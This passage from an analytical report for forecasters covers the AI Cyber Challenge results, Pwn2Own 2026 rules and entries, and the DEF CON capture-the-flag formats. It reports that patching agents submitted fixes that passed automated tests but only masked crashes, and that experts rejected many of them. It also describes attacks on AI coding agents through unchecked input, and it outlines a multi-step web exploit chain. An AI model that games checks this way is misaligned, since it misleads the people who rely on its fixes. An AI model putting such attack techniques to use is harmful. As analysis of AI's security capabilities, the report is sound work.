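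Two agents tried to patch the 63 flaws. MultiRetrieval, a minimal agent from Team Atlanta's system, searches the code and writes a fix. It patched 31 flaws for $222 in model costs. Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, patched 33 for $120.

These tests were easier than the contest. The researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses known to lead to a planted flaw, and they gave the patching agents a working crash input for every flaw. The finalists had to find the flaws themselves while working on many projects at once. Still, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that applied these ordinary techniques reliably throughout the round would have finished in the top three.

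The finalists found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java, and these show most clearly what the finalists added. By subtraction, the fuzzer found two flaws that no finalist did, and neither the fuzzer nor any finalist found another seven. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta-scan tasks, where the system could read the proposed change and work out what input would reach it. Some were behind a check that random data almost never passes, such as a pattern the text must match or a layer of compression. A language model can read the check and write a short script that produces input that passes it.

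Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models, and the evidence is reasonably good. Trail of Bits, Theori and the Fuzzing Brain team added little besides language models to basic fuzzing, and all three found several flaws that fuzzing had missed. But the researchers did not switch components off one at a time to measure what each contributed, and they accept that longer fuzzing or a different fuzzer might have found more. For a question about AI in particular, 22 of 63 is a more informative result than 54 of 63, though it probably still slightly overstates AI's contribution.

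The patching experiment also showed how much success rates depend on who checks the patches. MultiRetrieval produced patches for 57 flaws that passed every automated test, but two experts rejected 26 of them. They also rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed. Some patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended on its own. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. If a forecasting question had only required patches to "pass the project's tests", MultiRetrieval would have been credited with fixing 90% of the flaws, compared with 49% after expert review.

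*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper about automated repair, points out that the organisers checked patches by hand after the round, so DARPA's figure of 43 is closer to the stricter standard. The finalists that were careful about what they submitted had far fewer bad patches than the simple agents. About 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were inaccurate.

### Real flaws: 18, 25 or 27

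The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counts 18 (6 in C projects and 12 in Java), along with 11 patches. A later count by Zhang and colleagues lists 25 (10 in C and 15 in Java), of which the systems patched 12.

Timing is the most likely reason. DARPA announced its total on the day of the awards, when confirming the flaws and reporting them to maintainers had barely started. Carney marked the figures on his slide as pending until that process ended. Zhang and colleagues worked later, from the full competition database.

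*Hack to the Future*, written by Helen Woeste for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, gives a third count. The fund, a non-profit, handled disclosure with the security firm Ada Logics. Their engineers received 27 candidate flaws and reproduced all of them, but not all turned out to be security problems. Maintainers had already fixed some, and OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Others fell outside the project's definition of a security flaw. POI, for example, warns users to expect any type of exception when it processes a document, so an input that only causes an exception doesn't qualify.

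That last category matters because the contest's rules were broader than many maintainers' definitions. As lkmidas explains, a proof could be any input that made the program crash, time out or run out of memory. Most of the Java flaws on Zhang and colleagues' list are stack overflows or memory exhaustion, and 13 of the 25 are in two projects, POI and PDFBox. Woeste doesn't name either project among those affected.

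The counts also depend on how flaws are grouped and how "zero-day" is defined. Three of the 25 are integer overflows in the same small networking tool, which a stricter reader might count as one flaw in three places. DARPA's 18 include a flaw in systemd, a core component of most Linux systems, that its maintainers had independently found and fixed, so whether it was still a zero-day depends on the definition.

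The question "Will the finalists discover at least 20 real zero-days?" would therefore resolve no on DARPA's page and yes on the later study, and the resolution would be disputed if the resolver used Woeste's account. Asking for a count instead of a percentage doesn't avoid the problem here. The criterion has to name the source and state whether a maintainer has to agree before a flaw counts.

### Whether planted bugs are a fair test

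The standard objection to the 86% figure is that planted bugs are easier to find than real ones, or at least different. An organiser who plants a flaw has to be able to trigger it, so every planted flaw has a known route from a harness, while a flaw in real code may not have one. Baseline runs of plain fuzzing found more than half the flaws, which also supports the objection. The organisers had deliberately made some of the flaws easy to find, and a few were backdoors that no ordinary programmer would write by accident.

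On the podcast, Carney defends the flaws as realistic and says no person or language model had seen them before. That is a fair point, but most were variations on known flaws, so having read about the originals could still have helped a model.

At least one of the planted flaws was probably harder than many of the flaws that real attackers exploit, though it was still a puzzle made for the contest. It was one of two flaws in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, that defeated every finalist. To reach it, a system had to produce input that was correctly encrypted and then encoded as text. The planted set is therefore easier than real flaws in some ways and harder in others, and nobody can tell from the 86% which difference matters more.

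The strongest reply is that in the same run, all seven systems also found at least one flaw that the organisers had not planted. Tyler Nighswander of Theori describes this on the podcast as the most surprising part of the project. His team had expected to solve planted problems, then noticed that its system was finding bugs the real maintainers didn't know about. Many of the projects had also been through years of automated testing in OSS-Fuzz, so the remaining flaws were not the easiest to find.

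Finding real flaws shows that the systems had learned more than how to spot the ones organisers planted. It doesn't validate the percentage, because the total number of real flaws is unknown, and 18 or 25 could be most of them or a tiny fraction. Maintainers also had no interest in several of those found. The real flaws are still better evidence than the planted ones that the skill is useful outside a contest.

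### What the systems' successors have found since

All these results describe systems from mid-2025, running on models such as GPT-4.1, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, so they are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Zhang and colleagues point to a jump in ability in early 2026, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with striking results in finding and repairing flaws. They expect stronger models to let builders simplify systems like these, but think combining models with conventional tools will remain useful because models still make things up.

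After the final, DARPA offered the seven teams up to $200,000 each for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite, by the scheme's end in March 2026, and that DARPA had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million available.

Woeste gives figures for individual teams, which probably overlap with that total. The Fuzzing Brain team reported 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 flaws in 16 projects. The team 42-b3yond-6ug, which placed sixth in the final, found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related components and ten zero-days elsewhere. Its results since the contest are consistent with the view that its score understated its system's ability.

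These numbers are more persuasive than the contest's in one respect, because maintainers have accepted many of the findings, but they are less controlled in almost every other. The teams chose their own targets, and people could intervene. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the teams also had to modify their systems to look for real flaws instead of synthetic ones, write reports that humans could read, and handle a wider range of inputs than the contest had required. This gives some support to those who doubted that planted bugs were a good test, because at least some of the points in 2025 rewarded skill at the contest itself.

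The finalists were not very impressed by Mythos. Nighswander called it "very cool" but said his field had already been working with this kind of capability for a while, and Trail of Bits staff stressed that their own tools were much cheaper to run. Nighswander's company and Trail of Bits both have competing systems to promote, so their comparison is weak evidence about which approach finds more vulnerabilities.

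If a forecaster ran a 2026 model on the same 63 flaws to get an up-to-date number, the result would be hard to trust, because DARPA has published the contest's tasks and newer models may have been trained on them. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in their patching tests by choosing a model whose training data ended in October 2024, before the final. A fair test of a model trained after the release would need newly planted flaws.

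## Pwn2Own: announced targets, live attempts and the entry limits of 2026

Contestants at Pwn2Own attack current, fully patched products, such as Windows 11 or a Google phone, using zero-days they have found themselves rather than flaws planted for the contest. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) runs the event. Through this programme, the security company Trend Micro, now using the brand TrendAI, buys vulnerabilities from researchers all year round and reports them to the products' makers. To "pwn" a device is hacker slang for taking control of it, and the first contestant to do so normally wins a laptop or the device itself, as well as cash.

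A win at Pwn2Own is better evidence of attacking skill than anything in the AI Cyber Challenge, where causing a crash was enough. Pwn2Own entrants have to run code of their own choosing on the target, past the defences a criminal would face. Criminals want these flaws too, and attackers went on to exploit the SharePoint bugs that contestants showed in 2025, according to *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026). But the public part of an entry lasts minutes, and the search for the flaw, where AI would matter most, happens in private beforehand.

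### An entry from start to finish

Dustin Childs, ZDI's head of threat awareness, published the targets for the Berlin contest on 12 March 2026, nine weeks before it opened. He listed 31 targets in ten categories, with a prize for each target. The prize was $20,000 for taking over Chroma, a database used with AI models, and $250,000 for breaking out of a virtual machine run by Microsoft's Hyper-V.

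The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) required entrants to the Berlin contest to register by email by 5 p.m. on 7 May, with a separate form for each target. Entrants had to be adults and demonstrate their entries in person. A company could register only once. If several people registered for the same target, ZDI would draw their order at random.

On the day, a contestant gets three ten-minute attempts within half an hour. The target runs the latest updates with default settings. The contestant starts the exploit with a single command and can't intervene until it is time to show that it worked, often by making the target open its calculator. After a failed attempt, they can use some of the remaining time to repair the exploit.

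Success on stage is provisional until ZDI and the vendor check in private whether they already knew about any of the flaws used. For this check, the contestant hands over the working exploit and a white paper explaining every flaw in it. If every flaw is new, the entry is a full win. If ZDI or the vendor already knew of one, perhaps from an earlier attempt at the same contest, the entry is a *bug collision* and earns less. Under the rules, ZDI doesn't have to pay for a collision at all, but it usually does. The vendor then has 90 days to fix the flaws before ZDI publishes the details.

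The entries below come from the *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* results posts for the first and last days (Zero Day Initiative, 2026; Childs, 2026).

| Team and target | Listed prize and points | Outcome | Received |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEVCORE, Windows 11 | $30,000, 3 points | Full win on the first day | $30,000, 3 points |
| Viettel, Windows 11 | $30,000, 3 points | Full win in the fifth round | $7,500, 3 points |
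| Compass Security, Claude Code | $40,000, 4 points | Collision with an earlier attempt | $20,000, 2 points |
| Summoning Team, Red Hat Linux | $20,000, 2 points | One of its two flaws was already known | $7,000, 1.5 points |
| Summoning Team, VMware ESXi | $150,000, 15 points | Ran out of time | Nothing |

A question that asks whether someone will "hack" Claude Code at Pwn2Own would be ambiguous in a case like the third row. Compass Security's exploit worked on stage, so a reporter could fairly have written that the team hacked Claude Code, but ZDI recorded a collision. Requiring "at least one full win, according to ZDI's results post" would remove the ambiguity.

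### Points, cash and the draw

The entrant with the most points at the end becomes Master of Pwn, the overall winner. A target's points are its listed prize divided by $10,000. DEVCORE took the title in Berlin with four full wins, against Microsoft Edge (17.5 points), Exchange (20), SharePoint (10) and Windows 11 (3). It received the full prize each time, so its 50.5 points correspond to $505,000.

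The cash prize falls with each later win against the same target. In the two Windows 11 entries, Viettel earned a quarter of what DEVCORE did for the same kind of work. Points don't fall, because ZDI doesn't want a bad draw to decide the title. Points are therefore a better measure of a team's performance than prize money, which also depends on luck. The answer to a forecasting question such as "Will any team win more than $250,000?" depends partly on the draw.

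The draw can still lower a team's score when two teams have found the same flaw. The team that goes first gets a full win and the other gets a collision, even if both found the flaw independently months earlier. This happened repeatedly with AI products in 2026. Four teams attacked Claude Code in Berlin with similar bugs, and TrendAI's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) lists two of the four as collisions with flaws already shown there. If many teams search with the same few language models, they will probably find the same bugs more often, and luck will matter more. It would take several more contests to tell whether that is happening.

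A contestant who withdraws an entry after the contest has started loses half the points it would have earned, while one who fails on stage loses none. On a literal reading of the rules, a team that learns during the contest that a vendor has patched the flaw it planned to use does better to attempt the exploit and fail than to withdraw. The number of failed attempts is therefore a poor guide to how often exploits fail under pressure.

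### What announcing the targets does

Teams have at least nine weeks to prepare, and usually longer, because most targets return year after year. A team can work on Windows or Chrome for as long as it likes and enter when it has a working exploit. The ten-minute limit tests only whether that exploit is reliable.

The announcement also tells vendors which products contestants will attack, though not how. The targets run any updates that vendors release before the contest. According to TrendAI's article, this makes a frequently updated product such as Ollama, which runs language models on a user's own computer, less attractive to contestants. A contestant can spend weeks on an exploit and then find that it doesn't work on the newest version.

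A researcher known as ggwhyp tried to enter a working Firefox exploit in Berlin that used a web page to take control of a Windows computer. ZDI rejected the entry, and ggwhyp reported the flaws to Mozilla, which fixed them in Firefox 150.0.3 in the week of the contest. Childs confirmed to Security Point Break that the fix "ended up knocking out other Firefox entries from the competition" (*Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own*, 2026). At least one Firefox entrant withdrew on the first day, though ZDI's post doesn't give the reason.

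A forecaster predicting whether anyone would take over Firefox in Berlin could have known everything about the entrants' skill and still been wrong, because the outcome depended on whether one person outside the contest emailed Mozilla. Firefox did become safer that week, with one set of flaws removed, but several people had evidently been able to break it a few days earlier.

### Prizes that nobody claims

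In most cases, an unclaimed prize is very weak evidence that the product is secure, even if the prize is large, because nobody tried to win it.

A product can go from having no entrants to having one without becoming less secure. ZDI introduced attacks on phones through the USB port at its 2025 contest in Ireland, but *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that no one submitted an entry. In 2026 a contestant from KAIST Hacking Lab, at a South Korean university, registered a USB attack on Google's Pixel 10. Dynamo, an Nvidia program for serving AI models, was one of three AI targets that nobody attempted in Berlin, but it had an entrant by October, with the prize still at $40,000.

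Sometimes a contestant enters but the exploit doesn't appear. On the second evening of the 2025 contest in Ireland, Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*, promised readers "that big WhatsApp exploit everyone is talking about" for the next day, but it never came. Childs wrote the following year that the contest had come close to seeing one, and that ZDI knew the bugs were out there. The probability on a 2025 forecasting question about WhatsApp would have risen sharply on the last night before the question resolved no.

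A failed attempt isn't much better evidence. On the last day in Berlin, Giuseppe Calì of Summoning Team ran out of time trying to exploit VMware ESXi, which runs virtual machines on company servers. The same day, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs won $200,000 for breaking out of ESXi and into a second virtual machine on the same computer. Without the STARLabs entry, nobody would have exploited ESXi in Berlin, even though it would have had the same flaws.

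The Oracle Autonomous AI Database appears to have gone unbeaten, since ZDI's first-day results record only one attempt on it, which failed. Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026) reports that FuzzingLabs, a team that couldn't get into the contest, had a way to break into the database. However, TrendAI's report on the event lists the database among the products that contestants successfully attacked. That seems to be a mistake, since TrendAI's article on AI targets agrees with ZDI's results, but the report came from the organiser, and someone could easily have used it to resolve a forecasting question.

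A contestant gives up the exploit, and the vendor then repairs the flaw. Someone who could sell an iPhone exploit for more elsewhere, or who wants to keep using it, therefore has a reason not to enter.

A rough calculation shows how little an unclaimed prize should move anyone. Say a forecaster is 90% sure that somebody in the world can break into a certain phone, and thinks that, if so, there is a 20% chance that such a person will enter and succeed. The prize then goes unclaimed. The new probability that somebody can break the phone is

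(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1) = 0.72 / 0.82, or about 88%.

The numbers are invented, but the result would change much only if the entry rate were far higher. At an entry rate of 80% instead of 20%, the probability would fall to about 64%.

ESXi's own history fits this. Nobody exploited it at Pwn2Own until 2025, and then contestants did so two years running.

### Berlin, May 2026: more exploits than places

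The Berlin contest ran from 14 to 16 May, alongside the security conference OffensiveCon. It paid $1,298,250 for 47 zero-days. DEVCORE won with 50.5 points, about twice as many as STARLabs, which came second with 25.

Berlin was also the first Pwn2Own in the contest's 19 years to fill up. Every attempt needs a slot on the schedule, the right hardware and ZDI staff to check the flaws afterwards, so the number of entries is limited. ZDI received close to 100 entries in the last 72 hours of registration. Childs told Security Point Break that ZDI had clearly been wrong about the rate of late entries.

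The sources differ on when registration closed. The rules set the deadline at 5 p.m. on 7 May, and Security Point Break gives 7 May as the closing date. TrendAI's report says ZDI closed submissions ahead of the planned deadline, which suggests an earlier date, while Hackread says ZDI closed registration "early on 7 May". Most likely, ZDI stopped taking entries on 7 May some hours before 5 p.m., which would fit all four accounts. However, no source gives the hour, and Hackread isn't very careful (it names GitHub Copilot as a target, which wasn't on the list). It is reasonably certain that the organiser says it closed early, and that it had begun choosing between entrants. One researcher, Ryotkak, spent three weeks trying to register before hearing that the contest was full.

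Nobody has published a reliable count of the people turned away. Security Point Break repeats a figure of more than 150 from the website AwesomeAgents.ai, but says it hasn't verified the number. The group xchglabs reportedly had 86 vulnerabilities ready, in products including Docker, Ollama and Nvidia's software.

Some of the rejected researchers then went public. In the best-documented case, Mozilla had seen videos of ggwhyp's exploit, but as far as it knew, nobody had published the code. Most of the others named in the reports were also sending their flaws to the vendors, as ZDI had asked. People began to talk of "revenge disclosures", a phrase that, like Hackread's headline, misleadingly suggests the researchers published working attacks.

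The total of 47 is therefore a bad measure of how many zero-days people could find in May 2026. The number of slots limited the total, and some slots went unused because accepted entrants withdrew more often than ZDI had expected. A question such as "Will contestants in Berlin demonstrate at least 60 zero-days?" would have resolved no, even though more people had working exploits that year than ever before.

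### Where the 450% comes from

Many people will have heard the claim that AI caused a 450% rise in submissions to Pwn2Own Berlin, or five and a half times as many as before. The figure traces back to Security Point Break's article, which attributes it to ZDI.

The article reports that "ZDI program submissions" rose 450% in a year. ZDI buys vulnerabilities year-round, and most submissions to the program have nothing to do with Pwn2Own. The article then turns directly to contest entries, and near the end it treats the two as the same thing. No published figure shows how much contest entries grew. The 450% figure also isn't in quotation marks, so it is the reporter's paraphrase of what Childs confirmed.

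Childs said that the rise in entries was "the direct result" of researchers using AI to find bugs and to write the documents they need to register. That is good evidence about the cause, since ZDI reads the submissions, but it covers two different effects. AI tools that find flaws add real entries, while tools that only fill in forms make it easier to submit poor ones.

ZDI now uses AI agents to sort submissions, and Childs said that an analyst looks at 20 cases "instead of 1,000". Those figures were probably only an illustration, but if the ratio is close to typical, most of the extra submissions are duplicates or rubbish, and the number of genuine vulnerabilities could have grown by far less than 450%. A forecasting question based on ZDI's submissions would mostly measure how easy it has become to write a plausible report.

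### Ireland, October 2026: the new limits

ZDI responded by changing who could enter. On 21 July, eleven weeks before its contest in Cork, it published new conditions, which Childs put down to the "overwhelming" number of registrations and last-minute entries in Berlin. The Zero Day Initiative's rules for Ireland had four limits that matter here:

- A contestant must have earned at least $15,000 in bounties from ZDI over their lifetime, at earlier contests or by selling it flaws.
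- ZDI could waive this for up to ten entries, at its own discretion.
- Registration closed at 80 entries, or on 1 October if that came sooner.
- Nobody could enter more than five targets.

None of these limits applied in Berlin. A forecaster who wrote a question in June about newcomers in Ireland would reasonably have assumed that entry was open, but that assumption was wrong by the end of July.

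The cap of 80 entries didn't end up limiting the contest. Zero Day Initiative's schedule, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026* (2026), reports "more than 60 entries total". The bounty rule may have kept people out, or researchers may have had fewer exploits for phones and printers than for AI tools. ZDI hasn't published how many entries it refused.

The first day had 21 entries, and *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (Muncaster, 2026) reports 32 zero-days. One of the day's failed entries came from Ikotas Labs, a Japanese company that could not get its exploit of a Brother printer to work in the time allowed (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). Ikotas went on to win the contest. *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company broke into a Pixel 10 at the very end, earning $300,000. A remote attack on the Pixel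 was worth 30 points, the same as fifteen printer exploits.

*Pixel 10 Hacked 3 Times at Pwn2Own Ireland Despite Patches* (Jungco, 2026) reports that three teams took over the phone remotely. Going later doesn't seem to have reduced the teams' prizes in the usual way, since Ikotas went last and still received the full listed prize. Perhaps the earlier successes were collisions, which left the top prize open. Xint, the second-placed team, certainly had a collision and received $150,000. *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the total for Pixel exploits at $560,000, which is 44% of everything ZDI paid out in Cork.

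A single attempt can carry a $300,000 prize, so dollar totals fluctuate widely. The number of zero-days is steadier, but it counts flaws rather than successful attacks. DEVCORE needed four flaws to get through Edge's defences in Berlin, so that one win added four to the total. A well-defended product that is breached can therefore add more zero-days than a weak one.

| | Zero-days | Paid |
|---|---|---|
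| Berlin 2025 | 28 | $1,078,750 |
| Berlin 2026 | 47 | $1,298,250 |
| Ireland 2025 | 73 | $1,024,750 |
| Ireland 2026 | 98 | $1,262,000 |

The 2025 figures for Ireland are from Childs (2025), in *Pwn2Own Ireland 2025*. Zero-days rose by 68% in Berlin and 34% in Ireland, while payments rose by a little over 20% in both. These four increases can't show whether AI made flaws cheaper, because ZDI changed the targets and the prizes at both contests, expanded Berlin's single AI category into four, and turned people away.

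The rules scheduled the Irish contest for 6 to 9 October, but the Zero Day Initiative's list of blog posts dates the final results to 8 October. If a forecasting question had stayed open until the announced last day, anyone who read the blog could have answered it using the published results.

### What the limits mean for a new AI entrant

A start-up that has never sold ZDI anything might finish building an AI hacking system in August 2026 and want to prove itself at Pwn2Own in Cork. It could try to earn $15,000 in bounties before October, competing with everyone else who is now submitting AI-found bugs, or it could ask for one of the discretionary places.

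The contest may have room for fewer newcomers than it appears. Childs's announcement offers places to "up to 10 new contestants", but the rules allow up to ten entry registrations from people who don't meet the bounty condition, and elsewhere they use "registrations" for individual entries. If the word has the same meaning here, two newcomers with five targets each could fill the whole allowance. The rules also state that they take precedence over anything else ZDI publishes. ZDI may never have meant this, but anyone writing a forecast question about newcomers would need to specify whether it counts teams or entries.

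It isn't clear whose bounties count when a company enters. A start-up that hires a researcher who has earned $50,000 from ZDI might qualify through that person, or the researcher could register under their own name. The bounty rule is therefore probably less of an obstacle to AI than it looks, because the groups most likely to build a strong system already employ people with a record at Pwn2Own. The rule mainly stops outsiders, such as an academic lab with an unusual idea.

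The limit of five targets matters more for AI, because it takes away the advantage of being able to study every product on the list at the same time, which a small human team can't do. In Cork, all the targets other than phones and WhatsApp were worth 49 points together, so a system that broke every one of them would have outscored a team with only a remote Pixel exploit, which was worth 30. Under a five-target limit, the system could have scored at most 21 points on those targets (5 for a Sonos speaker and 4 each for four others), fewer than the Pixel team.

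So under the 2026 rules, the answer to "Will an AI team become Master of Pwn?" depends mainly on whether an AI can break a flagship phone. Under Berlin's rules, it would have depended more on whether an AI can break many targets at once, which AI systems may well be able to do long before they can break a flagship phone. The cap most hurts entrants like the xchglabs group, which had 86 vulnerabilities.

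Each company can also register only once, so a firm with both human hackers and an AI product can't enter them separately and let people compare the results. That comparison would be the most informative experiment Pwn2Own could host.

The limits may change again next year. The rules let ZDI change or cancel the contest at any time, for any reason and without notice, and alter the target list if a vendor releases a new version. In its article, TrendAI expects both more submissions and more withdrawals in 2027, which would give ZDI a reason to adjust the limits. A question that runs for more than one edition should state what happens if an AI team applies and ZDI refuses it. Annulling the question seems fairer than resolving it as no, but only if the team shows publicly that it applied.

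### AI as the target and AI as the attacker

Of the 31 targets in Berlin, 13 were AI products. They included three coding agents (programs that write and run code on a user's instructions): Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, and Cursor. Headlines about AI "falling" at Pwn2Own usually refer to people attacking one of these products. Someone who searches for "Claude Code Pwn2Own success" could therefore find a result about people hacking Claude Code and mistakenly use it to resolve a question about AI's ability to hack.

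These wins also reveal little about the models inside the products. TrendAI's report traces the failures to what it calls the trust boundary problem, where a product accepts input from an outside tool or file without checking it. For Pwn2Own Ireland, ZDI ruled out attacks that work by persuading a model to do something malicious, and required that any prompts in an entry work regardless of the model. A valid exploit of Claude Code therefore has to use a flaw in the software around Claude, and putting a smarter model in the same software would leave it just as exposed.

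Neither the Berlin rules nor the Irish ones address whether entrants may use AI in their attacks. The rules list prohibited actions in detail, including pressing a button on a smart speaker, so it is safe to conclude that AI is allowed. Childs seemed relaxed about it in March, telling people in one paragraph to set aside their "vibe coding" (letting an AI write the program) and in another welcoming the best in the world, "vibe coded or not".

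One rule comes close to addressing AI use by requiring the white paper to include "contestant-authored" comments on the code. This may be meant to stop contestants from submitting a chatbot's explanation of a flaw they don't understand. If so, the rule wasn't strict, since TrendAI's article reports that nearly everyone used a language model to help with the white paper. Teams who don't speak English found it useful for translation, according to the article.

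Pwn2Own contestants must be adults who attend in person, so an AI system can't register, and a person must be on stage to press the key that launches the exploit. Every exploit then runs without human help, including those that people wrote entirely by hand. Read literally, the rules could even allow the command to start an AI agent that works out its attack as it runs. That would be risky with a ten-minute limit, and no one is known to have tried it.

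ZDI has asked some contestants how they used AI, but only informally. TrendAI's article, whose writer sat in on some of the private checks in Berlin, reports that every team in those sessions had used a language model at some stage. Many had used coding agents to look for bugs and got a lot of false alarms. Some used AI mainly to develop the exploit, for instance to disguise it from security software. Nobody in those sessions reported using Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable hacking model, so the Berlin results are weak evidence of what the strongest systems could have done.

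The summary at the top of that article drops the qualification and says "every team". According to TrendAI's longer report, most contestants used AI agents and a small number worked entirely without AI. Both accounts can't be true of the whole field, and the longer report is more believable because the article's claim rests on the sessions that one person attended. Either way, nearly all of Berlin's entrants were what capture-the-flag contests call AI-assisted teams. "Will a team that uses AI win Pwn2Own?" is therefore no longer a useful forecasting question, because the answer is almost certainly yes.

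It is much harder to establish whether there was an AI team, with agents doing the work and people only supervising. ZDI's results list the people or the company, the type of flaw, the prize money and the points, but not how the contestants found the flaw. None of the published results from Berlin or Cork credits an entry to an AI, nor does any winner's account in the press.

Xint, the runner-up in Cork, is the AI security business of Theori, which came third in the AI Cyber Challenge. It sells a system that hunts for vulnerabilities. The company has previously said, in *Announcing Xint Code* (Leano, 2025), that its tool found critical flaws in three databases "with zero human intervention" and beat every human team in that category at another contest, ZeroDay Cloud. In Cork, ZDI's schedule listed Xint's entries under the names of its researchers, such as Taisic Yun against LiteLLM and Joohyun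 Park against a Philips smart-home hub.

Xint published dozens of blog posts in 2026, but by late November none covered its Pwn2Own result. A company selling an AI product would normally advertise a second place that its AI had earned unaided, so the silence suggests that people did a good deal of the work. This is only a hint, because vendors had until early January to fix the flaws and Xint may have been waiting for them. It didn't wait in December 2025, though, when it announced its database wins with the fixes still pending. Xint's tools were surely involved somewhere. In September the company had described finding a flaw in a Pixel driver in three hours without the source code.

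If Ikotas's last attempt on the Pixel had failed, Xint, which builds AI hackers, would probably have been Master of Pwn. The question "Will an AI win Pwn2Own Ireland 2026?" would then have been hard to resolve, because the results page lists humans and nobody has said whether they or the AI found the bugs.

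## The DEF CON capture-the-flag final and its machine entrants since 2016

Unlike Pwn2Own, the DEF CON capture-the-flag final, held in Las Vegas each August, has had a machine compete as a separate entrant. In 2016 the organisers let Mayhem, an automated hacking system, play against 14 human teams, and it came last. No machine seems to have played in the main final under its own name since. Human teams do use AI agents, but the agents' contribution is hard to measure.

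### How teams get in

Teams first play a 48-hour Jeopardy qualifier, which CTFtime lists as online and open to anyone. The best advance to the final in Las Vegas, but the number of places varies. *A New Order for a New Era*, a notice from Order of the Overflow, which ran the contest at the time, lists 24 teams in the 2018 final. There were 16 in 2020. SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025), by a player whose team came eighth, gives the number as 12. A team of the same relative strength could therefore have reached the final in one year and missed it in another.

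Some places in the final have gone to teams that qualified by routes other than the qualifier. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2020 QUALS* reserved places for the reigning champion and the winners of several other contests, and left the rest to the best remaining teams in the qualifier. The organisers promised to fix the number of qualifier places beforehand with a cryptographic commitment, so that they couldn't move the cut-off after seeing the scores. One of the other contests, planned for DEF CON China, was cancelled because of COVID.

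The qualifier is itself a hard contest. In Waybird Machine, a 2026 challenge, a website downloads pictures from addresses that users supply, and its database contains a hidden flag. *DEFCON CTF 2026 Quals* (2026), by a member of the team that came seventh, explains one way to get the flag. The attacker supplies an address that the site's safety check and its downloader read differently, so the site contacts a file server on its own machine. The attacker then uses an enormous username to smuggle in commands that make the file server send a prepared file to the database. The database runs the instructions in the file and reveals the flag. An agent that found only one of these weaknesses would score no points.

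The human teams are also large. The seventh-place team combined five Korean groups. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) reports that roughly 73 people took part for its Brazilian team, which finished 28th out of 686. An AI system that beat such a team would have beaten dozens of people sharing the work rather than a single expert.

### How the final is scored

The final is mainly an attack-defence contest in which teams score points for stealing flags, protecting services and keeping them working. In 2025 the game network was open for 16 hours over three days, but teams could study the programs and write exploits overnight.

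The final also includes two other games, according to SRLabs. In *King of the Hill*, teams submit solutions to a problem that changes every round, and the organisers rank the teams by how well their solutions perform. One such problem is to write the shortest attack code that can read a flag, with more characters forbidden each round. In *LiveCTF*, one player from each team races an opponent to solve a puzzle on a live stream. The organisers design the puzzles so that a top player can solve them in under an hour.

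A team can steal flags without finding the flaw itself, because it can record attacks that arrive over the network and replay them against others. The SRLabs player's team did this with Jukebooox, a virtual jukebox that attackers could exploit by uploading malicious songs. Nobody on the team knew enough about audio modulation to write an exploit quickly, so they captured someone else's and collected flags with it. Teams can also copy each other's patches, which are public, and some teams have planted backdoors in theirs to catch anyone who does. An AI entrant could therefore score well by copying quickly, without discovering much.

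OtterSec goes further, arguing that being best at finding exploits or writing patches often hardly matters in attack-defence contests. Preparation can count for more, including building tools that disguise a team's own attacks and automatically reproduce those of other teams. Josh Wang, a player interviewed by Georgia Tech, considers this a strength of the format because it rewards good infrastructure and tooling. The final therefore tests a large group's preparation and coordination as well as its hacking skill. King of the Hill may suit AI better. OtterSec considers contests to write the shortest code "kinda doomed" because language models are good at improving a solution step by step.

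Points have no fixed scale from year to year. The winner had 970 in 2020 and 578,103 in 2026, so a question about whether an entrant will exceed a given score can't be interpreted until the organisers publish that year's rules.

### A new organiser every few years

DEF CON chooses a group to run the contest, and that group writes the rules and designs the qualifier, the final and the scoring. DEF CON lists eight such groups since 1996, and none since 2002 has lasted more than five years.

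| Years | Organisers | Winners | Notable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | Legitimate Business Syndicate | PPP in 2016 and 2017 | A machine entrant in 2016 |
| 2018–2021 | Order of the Overflow | DEFKOR00T, PPP, A\*0\*E, Katzebin | King of the Hill |
| 2022–2025 | Nautilus Institute | Maple Mallard Magistrates, all four years | LiveCTF |
| From 2026 | Benevolent Bureau of Birds | Blue Water in 2026 | Partial refunds for stolen flags |

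Each of the last three groups introduced a new element in its first year. King of the Hill helped general programmers such as Hume (2018), who was glad, in *DEF CON 26 CTF Writeups*, to have challenges he could do without experience of writing exploits. Refunds, which the organisers call rebates, helped teams with good traffic-analysis software, because a team could recover some of the points it lost for a stolen flag if it found that flag in its recordings of network traffic.

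The organisers see change as part of the job. Order of the Overflow wrote in its *OOO Philosophy* that the contest "must innovate, or it will stagnate and die". When DEF CON last looked for new organisers, The Overseers Collective, one of the candidates, argued for a "format revolution" in its *DEF CON Capture the Flag Organizers Proposal* (2025). Had DEF CON chosen them, a forecast based on the 2025 format would have been resolved by a quite different game.

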